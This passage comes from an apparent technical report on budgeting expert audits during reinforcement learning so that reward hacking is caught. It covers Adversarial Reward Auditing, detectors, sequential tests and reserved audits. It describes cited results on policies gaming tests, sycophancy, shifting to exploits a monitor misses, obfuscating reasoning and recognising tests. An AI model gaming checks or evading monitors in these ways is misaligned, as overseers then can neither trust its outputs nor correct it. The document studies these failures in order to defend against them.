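Experts judge a sample of the policy's current outputs, and the developer adds most of the verdicts to the reward model's training data and keeps some for testing. If the retrained reward model does better on the test verdicts, it replaces the old one, and policy training continues until experts judge the next sample. A developer whose reward comes from a test suite can keep the suite and train a detector to lower the reward for suspicious passes.

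How much the model learns depends on how varied the errors are. Suppose 400 audits find 60 errors, of which 50 are programs with stored results and the other ten each have a different fault. The verdicts probably give a detector enough examples to recognize stored results, but too few to recognize the other faults. The detector may also learn an accidental feature, such as the length of the programs, and penalize good outputs that share it.

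A verdict stays true as the policy changes, because B is wrong whenever it appears. Old verdicts are therefore worth keeping in the training data so that the reward model doesn't forget earlier exploits, but they no longer measure its current error rate, which can change quickly. In the runs with a tolerance for close answers, nearly every wrong answer became an accepted error within a tenth of the training. If training completes 50 steps a day, a verdict that takes two days arrives 100 steps late.

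A few hundred verdicts are usually too few to train a reward model from scratch, so the model still learns mostly from cheap ratings. The 2025 paper *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* proves that cheap preference data that meets certain conditions can reduce the amount of expert data needed. These conditions are sufficient, so cheap data that fails them could still help.

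How much information experts must supply depends on which distinctions the cheap data preserves. If raters consistently favor long answers but otherwise judge well, experts need only supply enough verdicts to correct the preference for length. If raters can't tell persuasive wrong proofs from correct ones, the expert verdicts have to provide all the information about that distinction.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

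To find exploits before the policy does, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against each other before the main training begins. The *Hacker* is a language model trained to find responses that a fixed reward model scores highly. The *Auditor* is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. The Hacker gets a higher reward when the Auditor mistakes its exploits for genuine responses, and the Auditor is trained on the Hacker's outputs.

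The Auditor then stops learning, and the main policy trains on the reward $R\,A^{\gamma}$, where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring responses, $A$ averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. At those averages, with $\gamma=2$, a genuine response would keep 79% of its reward and an exploit would keep 4%. The formula works only with positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it.

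The researchers tested three problems: *sycophancy* (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), overlong summaries, and programs that game their tests. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The column for the retrained reward model gives results after the researchers retrained that model on the Hacker's outputs, without using the Auditor.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward model | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
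|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score in the sycophancy task | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game their tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Problems solved on held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Both methods reduced exploits substantially, and the Auditor did so with almost no loss of helpfulness. Results were similar for two other models. The Auditor's advantage over retraining more likely comes from how it learned, or from how its output changes the reward, than from its continuous checks, which is the explanation Beigi and colleagues give. They describe a retrained reward model as a one-time fix, but it also scores every response, and the Auditor is also fixed during the main training.

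Despite its name, the Auditor does not supply expert verdicts. Its examples of genuine responses are ones that people preferred in the original ratings, which the researchers also checked against a ground-truth measure for each task. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker, and no expert has to label them. Instead, the method selects responses with a high value of

$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by how far the preferred one outscores the rejected one. $C$ compares the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one, in the reward model's internal activity, with the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's, and is 1 if they match. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, $G$ is 0.5. The Hacker's response then looks suspicious if $C=0.2$ ($S=0.4$) but not if $C=0.9$ ($S=0.05$).

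In an ablation, the researchers instead used exploits verified by the task's own measures. Sycophancy ended at 37.2% and test gaming at 19.8%, slightly worse than with the unlabeled exploits. The method therefore didn't need labels for exploits in these tasks, but it still needed ground truth for the genuine examples and the evaluation. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may also miss failures that match the preference direction or come from faults in the preference data. Persuasive wrong answers that raters preferred could fall into either group.

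The Auditor's accuracy is hard to judge because the reported figures are inconsistent. Among high-scoring responses, it misclassified 4% to 9% of the genuine ones and 4% to 9% of the exploits. But its AUC, the chance that it rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, was only 0.79 to 0.84. A detector with those error rates would have an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same responses, so the figures must come from different tests.

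An Auditor trained on one exploit also gave limited protection against a very different one. After training on sycophancy, its AUC for detecting test gaming was 0.58, close to chance. It reduced test gaming from 61% to 48%, while an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 20%. The Auditor could therefore miss a kind of error that the Hacker never finds, so experts still need to audit a minimum share of items chosen at random.

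### Labels and assumptions compared with direct penalties

Direct penalties need new verdicts throughout training. Li and colleagues' targeted scheme used about 1,350 audits in 40 steps. Error-rate correction may need fewer. With $f=0.2$ and $v=0.1$, about 200 verdicts on correct outputs and 200 on wrong ones are enough to estimate $1-f-v$ to within 10%. But if only 15% of outputs are wrong, finding 200 wrong ones takes more than 1,300 random audits. El Mansouri and colleagues avoided this search by changing numbers in correct answers to make wrong ones. They used 747 correct and 747 altered answers, but the altered ones may be easier to reject than the policy's own mistakes.

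| Method | Labels needed | Main assumption | Can it score B below A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct penalty | Verdicts on current outputs throughout training | Audits catch enough errors to outweigh the reinforcement of the rest | Yes, when an audit catches B |
| Error-rate correction | A few hundred to a few thousand verdicts, renewed as the policy changes | Errors are random and their rates are current | No |
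| Retrained reward model or detector | Enough verdicts to cover each kind of error, renewed as the policy changes | New errors resemble audited ones | Yes, if it has learned to recognize programs like B |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Preference data with verified good responses, but no labeled exploits | The Hacker finds the exploits that the policy will use | Yes, if the Auditor recognizes the exploit |

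Error-rate correction helps most with random mistakes and strict answer checkers, but it does little for a developer worried about accepted errors. Retraining the detector makes better use of scarce verdicts when many errors share a recognizable pattern, while a direct penalty doesn't require a pattern. A developer can use both by lowering an output's reward as soon as an expert rejects it and then using the rejection as a training example for the detector.

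## Setting the audit rate and the budget

A developer has to decide how many expert verdicts to buy, whether they become penalties or training examples. A single random audit can help measure the error rate, keep a rater careful and supply a penalty, so the developer can work out the audit rate each purpose needs and use the highest instead of adding the rates together.

### The rate each purpose needs

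Suppose each update uses a batch of 512 outputs, of which 5%, or about 26, are accepted errors. Training lasts 200 updates, people supply the cheap ratings, and each expert review costs $40.

When audits are used for measurement, the audit rate depends on how precise the estimate has to be and how often the developer wants a new one. Estimating a 5% error rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 456 random audits. If the developer wants a new estimate every 50 updates, those audits are drawn from 25,600 outputs, so the audit rate is 1.8%.

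Deterring careless raters takes a 10% audit rate in the earlier case, where skimming saves a rater 50 cents, the penalty is at most $5 and audits always expose skimming. If the required rate is above 100%, no audit rate will work, as Zarkoob and colleagues prove for peer grading. The required rate was above 100% for live ratings from a rater who approves everything, so the developer has to use gold items there. Gold items can reuse old verdicts, so deterrence need not add much to the expert budget.

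For direct penalties, the developer chooses how many errors audits should catch per update. If that number is $m$, the batch has $N$ outputs and a share $e$ of them are accepted errors, the audit rate is

$$p=\frac{m}{Ne}.$$

Catching an average of five errors per update takes an audit rate of about 20%. With inverse-probability weighting, the standard deviation of the correction is $\sqrt{(1-p)/m}$ times its intended size, where $p$ is the audit rate and $m$ is the average number of errors caught per update. This ratio is 40% at a 20% audit rate. At a 2% rate, audits catch only about half an error per update on average, and the ratio rises to 138%.

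| Purpose | Target in this case | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the error rate | Within 2 points, every 50 updates | 1.8% |
| Deterring careless raters | 50-cent saving, $5 penalty, perfect audits | 10% |
| Penalizing errors in training | Five caught errors per update | 20% |

The target of five is a judgment about noise, and reaching it doesn't guarantee success. In one of Li and colleagues' failed runs, a 10% budget allowed about 20 audits per step. These probably caught about ten errors, but the fixed penalty was too weak to offset the errors they missed. Weighting or a group-level correction has to make up for missed errors.

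### What the verdicts cost and where to spend them

The costs below assume that the auditor samples from the whole batch.

| Audit rate | Errors caught per update | Updates that catch none | Reviews over 200 updates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 60% | 2,048 | $82,000 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 7% | 10,240 | $410,000 |
| 20% | 5.1 | 0.3% | 20,480 | $819,000 |

Finding one error costs the price of a review divided by the error rate, or $40/0.05 = $800. Finding five errors per update for 200 updates therefore costs about $800,000, whatever the batch size. Doubling the batch would let the developer halve the audit rate, but experts would still do the same number of reviews. A better way to save money is to audit only approved outputs. If the cheap feedback approves half the batch, this finds the same errors at half the cost, but it misses good outputs that the feedback rejects.

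Direct penalties are easy to afford when a machine provides the expert verdict. If a full test suite costs 5 cents to run, 20,480 checks cost about $1,000. With human experts, time may be a tighter limit than money. If each review takes half an hour, a 20% audit rate requires 51 hours of expert work per update.

Better targeting lowers the cost of each catch. If 20% of the outputs selected by some signal are wrong, a catch costs $200 instead of $800. Five catches per update then cost about $205,000, plus the cost of random audits elsewhere, which may be affordable for an important run.

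A developer who can afford only the 2% rate should usually use the verdicts to train the reward model or a detector. Over the run, 2,048 random audits find about 102 errors and confirm about 1,946 good outputs. If the errors were used only as penalties, there would be about one every two updates. A detector trained on early verdicts can check every later output, and would find about five errors per update even if it recognized only a fifth of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of good outputs, there would be about five false alarms per update. Experts could review all ten flagged outputs per update for about $80,000 over the run. With the random audits, the total would be about $162,000, a fifth of the cost of random audits at 20%.

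This comparison assumes that the errors share a pattern the detector can learn from a few dozen examples. The developer also has to set aside some random verdicts to test the detector. *ACT as Human* (2025) gives a rough guide to budgeting for corrected training labels. In its method, one AI model labels data, a critic flags labels that look wrong, and people correct them. The paper recommends a human budget equal to the labeling model's measured error rate plus a buffer, because the critic misses some mistakes. A 10% buffer nearly closed the gap in final performance on four of six datasets.

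Trainers can also use audit verdicts to correct the reward for the check's known error rates. In a further test, Cai and colleagues used a stronger checking model to audit both approvals and rejections on mathematics problems. When they added the backward correction to the stronger model's appeals of rejected answers, average accuracy rose from about 33.0% to 34.5%. The gain is modest, and the correction still can't distinguish an accepted error from a correct output, so it is a poor use of expert time when accepted errors are the main concern.

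If the errors are too varied for a detector to recognize and audits catch too few of them for penalties to work, the expert verdicts are better used only for measurement. Four estimates at the 1.8% rate cost about $73,000. The estimates don't change the policy themselves, but the developer can use them to decide whether to continue, repair the cheap feedback or return to an earlier version.

For a separate evaluation, the developer can also choose how many outputs to collect. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share to send to experts when each cheap rating costs $c_g$ and each verdict costs $c_h$:

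$$p^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{D}{V-D}}.$$

$V$ is the variance of the verdicts, and $D$ is the average squared difference between the cheap rating and the verdict. For yes-or-no ratings, $D$ is the share of outputs on which the two disagree. If $D$ is at least $c_h/(c_h+c_g)$ times $V$, the cheap ratings aren't worth using and experts should judge every output.

With 50-cent ratings, 5% disagreement and 45% of outputs good, the best share of outputs to audit is 5.6%. It is 22% for the earlier sample of 400, where the ratings and verdicts disagreed on 17.5% of outputs and 67.5% were good. Using a reward model that costs a tenth of a cent per output lowers the first figure to 0.25%, because scoring more outputs is then a cheaper way to gain precision. The formula is less useful during training, when the developer has to pay for the cheap ratings anyway.

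*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) offers a way to check such a split afterward. The study uses expert labels to calibrate an AI judge, and having few of these labels adds to the final uncertainty. Calibration's share of the variance should equal the experts' share of the budget. If experts receive 30% of the money but calibration causes 60% of the variance, the developer should buy more expert labels. By this rule, the study should have labeled about 17% of its sample instead of 5%. Labeling 5% was still defensible, since it achieved 94% accuracy in ranking models at a fourteenth of the cost of using expert labels alone.

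### Changing the rate during training

Auditing at a single rate for the whole run spends too little at the start, when the developer knows least about the errors and an exploit can spread quickly. In the runs by Egashira and colleagues, nearly all the wrong answers exploited one loophole by about step 50. Auditing 20% of outputs for the first 20 updates and 2% afterward costs about $156,000, and the first stage catches about 100 errors in time to train a detector.

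Li and colleagues set the number of audits as a share of approvals. Spending on audits therefore falls if training turns accepted errors into honest failures, but not if it turns them into correct outputs, since those are approved too. The saving is small when errors are uncommon. If 26 of a batch's 256 approvals are errors, removing all of them reduces the audits by at most about 10%. The rule is more useful when approvals suddenly rise. If a new exploit raises them from 256 to 400, auditing 2% of approvals gives eight audits per update instead of five, even before anyone has noticed the exploit.

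The audit rate should never reach zero, because Moya and colleagues' impossibility results mean that developers can't rely on the training record alone to reveal accepted errors. The minimum rate depends on how long the developer is willing to let a new exploit go undetected. At a rate of 0.5%, experts review about 2.6 outputs per update, which costs about $20,000 over the training run. If an exploit appears in 10% of outputs, these audits have a 95% chance of catching it within about 12 updates. An exploit in 1% of outputs would take about 117 updates to catch with the same confidence, which may be too slow.

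Gold items need a similar schedule. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) reports that people who commission crowd work usually make a flat 10% to 30% of items gold. Three research teams had used 13%, 20% and 30% for the same task, extracting relationships from text. Bragg and colleagues replace the fixed share with a program that keeps a running estimate of whether the worker is skilled and still paying attention. Before each item, the program chooses whether to give the worker a gold item, give them a live one or dismiss them.

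The program tests a worker less once they look reliable, but it keeps testing occasionally because attention can lapse. The person commissioning the work sets the required accuracy. If that is 90%, for example, the program gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 9 for a wrong one, so it loses points on average with workers who are less than 90% accurate. In trials with Mechanical Turk workers, it scored up to 111% more than common fixed policies. The gain depends on how many weak workers there are to find.

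A drop in caught errors does not by itself justify fewer audits. At a 2% rate, 20 updates produce about ten catches. If the next 20 produce five, the drop could easily be chance, because 15 catches would split at least this unevenly about 30% of the time even if the error rate stayed the same. Catches also fall by half if errors become more persuasive and experts recognize 45% of them instead of 90%. They fall too if errors shift to outputs that a targeted scheme doesn't select, or if experts do fewer reviews.

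Even a real decline in errors may depend on the audits. Raters may be careful because they expect checks, and penalties may be suppressing a habit the policy still has, as when errors returned in Li and colleagues' run with a heavy penalty. The developer should therefore lower the audit rate in stages, and only after random audits of the current policy show that errors are rare. After any alarm, such as an unfamiliar exploit or an unexplained jump in approvals, the developer should return the rate to its starting level until the policy passes a new test.

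### Stopping an audit early

The number of audits in a test like this can depend on the results so far. In quality inspection, a *single sampling plan* sets how many items to inspect and how many defects to allow, as *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains. Under a *sequential* plan, the inspector instead checks after each item whether the evidence is strong enough to stop.

Suppose the developer considers a 5% error rate unacceptable and a 1% rate good. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1. Each good output multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each error multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. Each factor is the probability of that verdict at a 1% error rate divided by its probability at a 5% rate. The policy passes if the score reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20.

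The policy passes after 73 audits with no errors, or after 113 with one error. It fails if there are three errors in the first 47 audits. If the true error rate is 1%, the test takes about 115 audits on average and costs about $4,600. A fixed plan with similar protection takes 181 audits, allows four errors and costs about $7,200.

The auditor can check the score after every verdict without weakening the guarantee. At a true error rate of 5%, the average multiplier is $0.95\times1.042+0.05\times0.2$, or 1, so the score doesn't rise on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. With an ordinary 95% confidence interval, an auditor who recalculates after every verdict and stops at the first favorable result will pass bad policies too often.

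Officials can use the same method to confirm an election result by checking randomly drawn paper ballots. *RAIRE* (2019) describes the BRAVO method, in which the auditor updates a score for each pair of winning and losing candidates and stops when every score exceeds $1/\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is the *risk limit*, the largest acceptable chance of confirming a wrong result. BRAVO also sets a maximum number of ballots. An audit of a policy needs a similar limit because, at a true error rate of about 2.5%, the score in the example drifts toward neither passing nor failing, and the test can take a long time.

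An audit's average length can also mislead someone booking experts. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) reports that an election audit with a 5% risk limit and a 5% margin takes about 2,400 ballots on average. For a 90% chance that the first sample is enough, officials need to draw roughly two to four times as many.

Experts often return verdicts in batches, so the auditor has to decide in advance when to check the score. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) considers checking after every ballot or only at the end of each round, and both schedules respect the risk limit. But checking after every ballot can pass an audit on early evidence that the full sample weakens. *PROVIDENCE* (2022) describes an election audit that passed with a measured risk of 5.4%, although the complete sample gave 36.6%. In the example above, a policy with 73 good outputs followed by four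 errors in the next 27 would pass if the score were checked after every verdict, although its score after all 100 would be only 0.08. Checking once per batch uses all the evidence and is easier to defend.

The inspection rules in BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* assume that defects occur randomly and independently. Training can violate this assumption, which can also affect ordinary error estimates. The auditor should therefore test one saved version at a time, with one output per prompt, and restart the score at 1 for each new version. Each test carries its own risk, so if ten versions all have a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%.

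### When the assumptions are wrong

The error rate is the most important input, but it is hard to know in advance. The table shows the effect of an error rate one tenth of what the developer assumed.

| | 5% accepted errors | 0.5% accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per batch of 512 | 25.6 | 2.6 |
| Caught per update at a 2% rate | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Caught per update at a 20% rate | 5.1 | 0.5 |
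| Updates that catch none at a 20% rate | 0.3% | 56% |
| Cost of each caught error | $800 | $8,000 |
| Rate needed for five catches per update | 20% | Impossible |

At the lower error rate, reviewing all 102,400 outputs would cost $4.1 million and still catch fewer than three errors per update. Batches ten times as large would contain enough errors, but catching five per update would cost about $8.2 million. Direct penalties from random human audits are therefore too expensive at this error rate, and auditing 2% of outputs would give a detector only about ten examples. Estimating the error rate also becomes more expensive, since getting within plus or minus 0.2 percentage points takes about 4,800 audits. Confirming that errors are rare becomes cheaper, however, because the sequential test passes after about 90 audits on average, which cost about $3,600.

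Small pilot audits often can't distinguish these cases. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains a model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, using automatic checkers that another AI model wrote. An expert judged 101 outputs that the checkers had accepted and found two (2.0%) wrong. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 7%, which includes both columns of the table.

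Before training, a developer can also test the cheap feedback on outputs with known faults. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) did this with texts built for 60 cases, ranging from faithful explanations to ones with padded citations or wrong decisions. The test exposed a checker that looked only at the final decision and so couldn't tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. But removing one important rule from the standard of truth changed 10% of all decisions, and an audit without that rule couldn't detect the change. Such tests also don't show how often the policy will produce each fault once training rewards it.

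The gain from an error matters most when the penalty is capped. If skimming saves a rater $1 instead of 50 cents, the required audit rate doubles to 20%. Likewise, suppose that in training, approval earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and the software allows no reward below −4. On average, an accepted error then scores worse than an honest failure only if the audit rate is above 20%. If the reward model scores persuasive errors at 2 instead of 1, the rate has to exceed 33%.

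Expert accuracy affects both the budget and the value of each rejection. The experts in the earlier example catch 90% of errors and wrongly reject 3% of good outputs. At a 20% audit rate and a 5% error rate, they would reject about 4.6 errors and 2.9 good outputs per update. Reviewing every rejection a second time adds about $60,000 to the cost of the run. At an error rate of 0.5%, this second review becomes essential because most rejected outputs are good.

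The right plan depends heavily on the error rate, so a larger pilot is worth paying for before committing to direct penalties. A pilot of 400 random audits would cost $16,000 and find about 20 errors if the error rate is 5%, but only about two if it is 0.5%.

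## Finding out when an audit scheme has stopped working

A pilot can only measure the policy before training. Once verdicts start to change the policy, audits may find fewer errors because the policy has improved, or because the audits miss the errors that remain. The developer needs measurements that distinguish these two cases.

### Keeping some audits out of training

An expert verdict on a fresh, randomly chosen output is a fair measurement of the policy that produced it, even if the verdict is then used as a penalty in training. But if training returns to the same prompt, the policy may have learned to avoid the error only on that prompt, so auditing it again would make the policy look better than it is. A detector also looks better than it is when tested on a verdict it was trained on. If the developer picks the saved version of the policy with the best audit results, part of that version's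 lead over the others is due to chance.

*Reserved audits* avoid these problems because their verdicts never affect a reward, a detector or the choice of a version. Before training, the developer randomly splits the prompts into a reserved set and a regular set. Experts audit outputs for both sets during the same updates, but the developer does nothing with the verdicts on reserved prompts except record them. The policy still trains on the reserved prompts with the cheap feedback, so the two sets differ only in whether the verdicts are used.

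Suppose the budget is 2,000 expert reviews. A reasonable split uses 1,500 for penalties and detector training, holds out 400, and keeps 100 for a different kind of check, described below. If 5% of outputs are errors and each audit covers a different prompt, the difference in error rate between the first two sets has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Splitting those 1,900 reviews evenly would lower it only to 1.0, and training would lose more than a third of its reviews. Holding out only 100 of the 1,900 would raise it to about 2.2.

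Suppose the experts find errors in 30 of the 1,500 training audits (2%) and 32 of the 400 reserved ones (8%). The 6-point gap is more than four times its standard error. The policy has learned to avoid errors mainly on prompts where an audit could lead to a penalty, so the developer should audit a wider range of prompts or train a detector that can correct errors on the rest. If both rates stay at 8%, the penalties are probably too weak or too rare. If both fall to 2%, the correction may have spread to the reserved prompts, but the policy may also have shifted to errors that the experts miss, which neither set would reveal because the same experts judge both.

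A gap can also be small because audits are sparse and most prompts in the training set have never led to a penalty. Re-auditing some prompts that did lead to a penalty makes the comparison more sensitive. If a targeting rule chose the training audits, their results need inverse-probability weighting before the comparison.

*VeriFine* (2026) uses a similar alarm in training models to reason about physical tasks. An AI judge supplies the reward and improves during training. A second judge, built from high-quality human annotations, separately scores the policy on a fixed set of tasks. When the training judge's reward rises without a matching gain on the fixed set, the system collects uncertain, inconsistent and high-impact cases from the newest policy and uses them to improve the training judge. But the second judge is also a model, so it can also misjudge unfamiliar outputs.

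Any audit has to use recent outputs. *No Free Checker* (Yu et al., 2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, notes that researchers rarely report both a checker's agreement with people and the gain from training with it, even though training can make the two diverge.

### When the policy learns what experts miss

A penalty works only on errors that the experts catch. Suppose they catch 90% of programs with stored results but only 10% of wrong programs that have a persuasive explanation. Approval earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, a caught error gets −9, and the audit rate is 20%. A program with stored results then earns

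$$1-10\times0.2\times0.9=-0.8$$

on average, while a persuasive wrong program earns $1-10\times0.2\times0.1=0.8$. Training therefore discourages the first kind of error and still favors the second over an honest failure. Reversing that would take a caught reward below −49, and if experts never caught the persuasive errors, no penalty would be large enough.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, produced this shift in Countdown-Code, using an automatic monitor instead of experts. The monitor detected every program that replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other exploit. The starting model, based on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, exploited the task in 4.7% of outputs. After training without a penalty for detected exploits, most outputs replaced the test. With a penalty, the policy stopped replacing the test,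 but about 26% of its outputs removed the rule that each number may be used only once, and the monitor detected none of these. The size of the penalty made little difference.

The same thing happened in six smaller tasks. In one, answers earned more reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". A policy trained with penalties used "indeed" consistently. Dropping flagged outputs instead of penalizing them also left exploits that the monitor mostly missed. Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors that would produce this result, so the experiments show that it can happen but not how often. Human experts also rarely have such a clearly defined blind spot, so the shift toward undetected exploits should be slower and less complete with them.

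Optimizing against a monitor can teach a model to hide what it is doing, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

The 100 remaining reviews can reveal a kind of error that the experts miss if reviewers apply a different method to outputs the experts have approved. Suppose that 8% of outputs have stored results and 2% are persuasive errors before training, and that afterward none have stored results and 10% are persuasive errors. The share that experts reject falls from 7.4% to 1%, although the true error rate is still 10%. If the experts caught 90% of errors, only about 0.1% of the outputs they approve would be wrong, and a second check of 100 would probably find nothing. Here, a reliable second check would find about nine errors. Finding none would be weaker evidence, since the error rate among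 approved outputs could still be about 3%.

The second method could be running the program on thousands of generated inputs for code, or using a formal proof checker or a mathematician with a week instead of a day for a proof. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI reviewers that accepted misleading write-ups by other AI systems, and that were much more likely to miss cheating when nobody told them what kind to look for. This is one practitioner's account and concerns AI reviewers, but the precautions take little effort. The second reviewer should examine the work without the policy's description of it and have a list of specific faults to look for.

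The second check also has to stay out of the reward. If the developer penalizes the errors this check finds, training will push the policy toward errors that both checks miss, and measuring those will require a third check. It is safer to use the findings to repair the experts' instructions or the test suite, then test the repaired version on new outputs with another method.

Ward and colleagues use verdicts without putting them in the reward. They add two sets of parameters to the model. Flagged outputs update only one set, which the developer deletes after training, while other outputs update both. In Countdown-Code, the final model almost never used any exploit. On a version of the task without loopholes, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. The method fails if what the deleted parameters learn from detected exploits doesn't generalize to undetected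 ones, and it often reduces task performance somewhat.

One of their experiments comes closer to sparse auditing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of other models at work, and labeled only a fifth of the recordings that showed cheating. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while the untrained model cheated on roughly 30%. This was a single run in which the model imitated fixed examples, so it is weak evidence about a policy that can find new exploits during training.

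### What a policy can predict about audits

Raters can learn to recognize gold items by comparing notes, but a policy can respond only to what is in its prompt and what training has already built into its parameters. If the software chooses the audits before the policy writes, the choice can leave a trace in the prompt, such as an extra instruction or a longer time limit. Errors then lose reward when the trace is present and gain it when the trace is absent, so training can teach the policy to behave well only when it sees the trace. [Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models sometimes recognize when they are being tested.]

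Drawing the audit sample after the policy has written its outputs prevents this, because the outputs can't depend on a draw that hasn't happened yet. Even a schedule that people could easily predict, such as auditing every tenth update, gives the policy nothing to react to unless the prompts in those updates look different.

A late draw doesn't help if only some kinds of prompt can be audited. Suppose half the prompts are math problems, which experts audit 20% of the time, and half ask for business plans, which can't be audited because their faults won't show for years. If an accepted error earns −9 when an audit catches it and 1 otherwise, it earns −1 on average in math and always earns 1 in a business plan. The policy can easily tell the two kinds of prompt apart, even though it can't tell which math answers will be audited.

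Whether errors grow in the business plans depends on how far an update on one kind of prompt changes the other. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work this out for a choice between two answers when training only subtracts the group's average. Here the two answers are an accepted error and an honest failure. If $z_j$ is the log-odds of the error on prompt $j$, one update changes it by about

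$$\Delta z_j\approx\eta\sum_i P_i\,\langle\nabla z_i,\nabla z_j\rangle,\qquad \mathbb{E}[P_i]=(n-1)\,h_i(1-h_i)\,\Delta r_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $P_i$ is the push from prompt $i$. The angle brackets measure how similarly the two prompts depend on the model's parameters. The expected push depends on the group size $n$, the probability $h_i$ of an error, and $\Delta r_i$, the average reward of an error minus the average reward of a failure.

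Suppose this similarity is 1 within each kind of prompt and 0.3 between them, and errors are equally common in both. Training on the business plans pushes their own errors up by 1, and training on the math problems pushes them down by 0.3, for a total of +0.7. If the reward for a caught error were −24, the push from the math problems would be four times as strong, or 1.2, and the total would be −0.2, so errors would fall in the business plans too.

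That success would not last, because the factor $h_i(1-h_i)$ shrinks as errors disappear from the math answers. Once errors make up only 1% of the math answers but 20% of the business plans, the push from the business plans is more than ten times the opposing push from the math answers. The audits would then find almost nothing, while errors in the business plans would be growing again.

### Evidence on carry-over to uncheckable tasks

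The most encouraging experiment is in *Countdown-Code* by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), which introduced that task. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. They then used reinforcement learning on 4,000 Countdown problems and tested the model on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. Another AI model judged whether each program that passed the visible tests had simply copied the answers from those tests.

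Without a penalty for exploits in Countdown, the cheating rate on HumanEval was 38%, up from 3% in the original model. The penalty reduced it to 15% and reduced the rate on LeetCode from 14% to 3%, with larger penalties working better. The model had overridden a test in Countdown but copied test answers in HumanEval, so the training seems to have changed a general tendency to cheat as well as one trick. But 15% is still five times the original rate, every exploit in Countdown was penalized, and all three tasks involve writing code. Penalizing only a few exploits on math problems may do much less to reduce cheating on business plans.

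Bad behavior also carries over from one kind of task to another. When Beigi and colleagues trained their Hacker only to game programming tests, its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it only on sycophancy raised test gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Errors that training reinforces on unauditable prompts could therefore spread to audited ones, where experts might notice them.

Bottman and Oblomkov show how carry-over can fail even within one task. In one of their settings, a model judges whether a program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can confirm. The reward has no such check for the answer "correct" and always pays it $b$. If a confirmed bug pays $r$ and the model's attempts succeed with probability $p$, honesty about a buggy program pays better only when

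$$pr>b.$$

One of their code models started with $p=0.735$, so with equal rewards it would earn more by calling every buggy program correct.

Experiments with small models tested this condition on programs, logic puzzles and grade-school math. Every run that started with $pr/b$ above 1 ended with the model giving the honest answer more than 20% of the time. On the harder logic puzzles, with $pr/b=0.92$, three runs ended with 20% to 47% honest answers after 160 steps. Three more runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, and ended with 0% to 0.2%. A real checker helps because it rewards the model for getting better at proving its answer.

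Raising the reward for the checkable answer helps only up to a point. At $pr/b=3$, both code models called about half of the *correct* programs buggy, because the effect of rewarding bug-finding had spread to programs without bugs. Starting with a large reward and then reducing it worked better. On the harder puzzles, this kept the honest share at 67% or more in three runs at the same ratio of 0.92. In audits generally, a policy may drift toward answers that avoid checking altogether, and the size of the reward for checkable answers determines how strongly.

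General quality partly carries over. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 either on 5,000 math problems scored by an automatic check or on 5,000 chat prompts scored by a reward model. An AI judge then compared the trained models' answers to open-ended questions with a reference model's answers.

| Training | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
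|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Math with an automatic check | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat with a reward model | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The math model gained 45% as much as the chat model on one test and 71% as much on the other. A model trained elsewhere on 46 times as many checkable questions did about as well as the math model, so more checkable data didn't close the gap with the chat model. But these scores measure which answers a judge prefers, and a policy can score higher while its errors become more persuasive.

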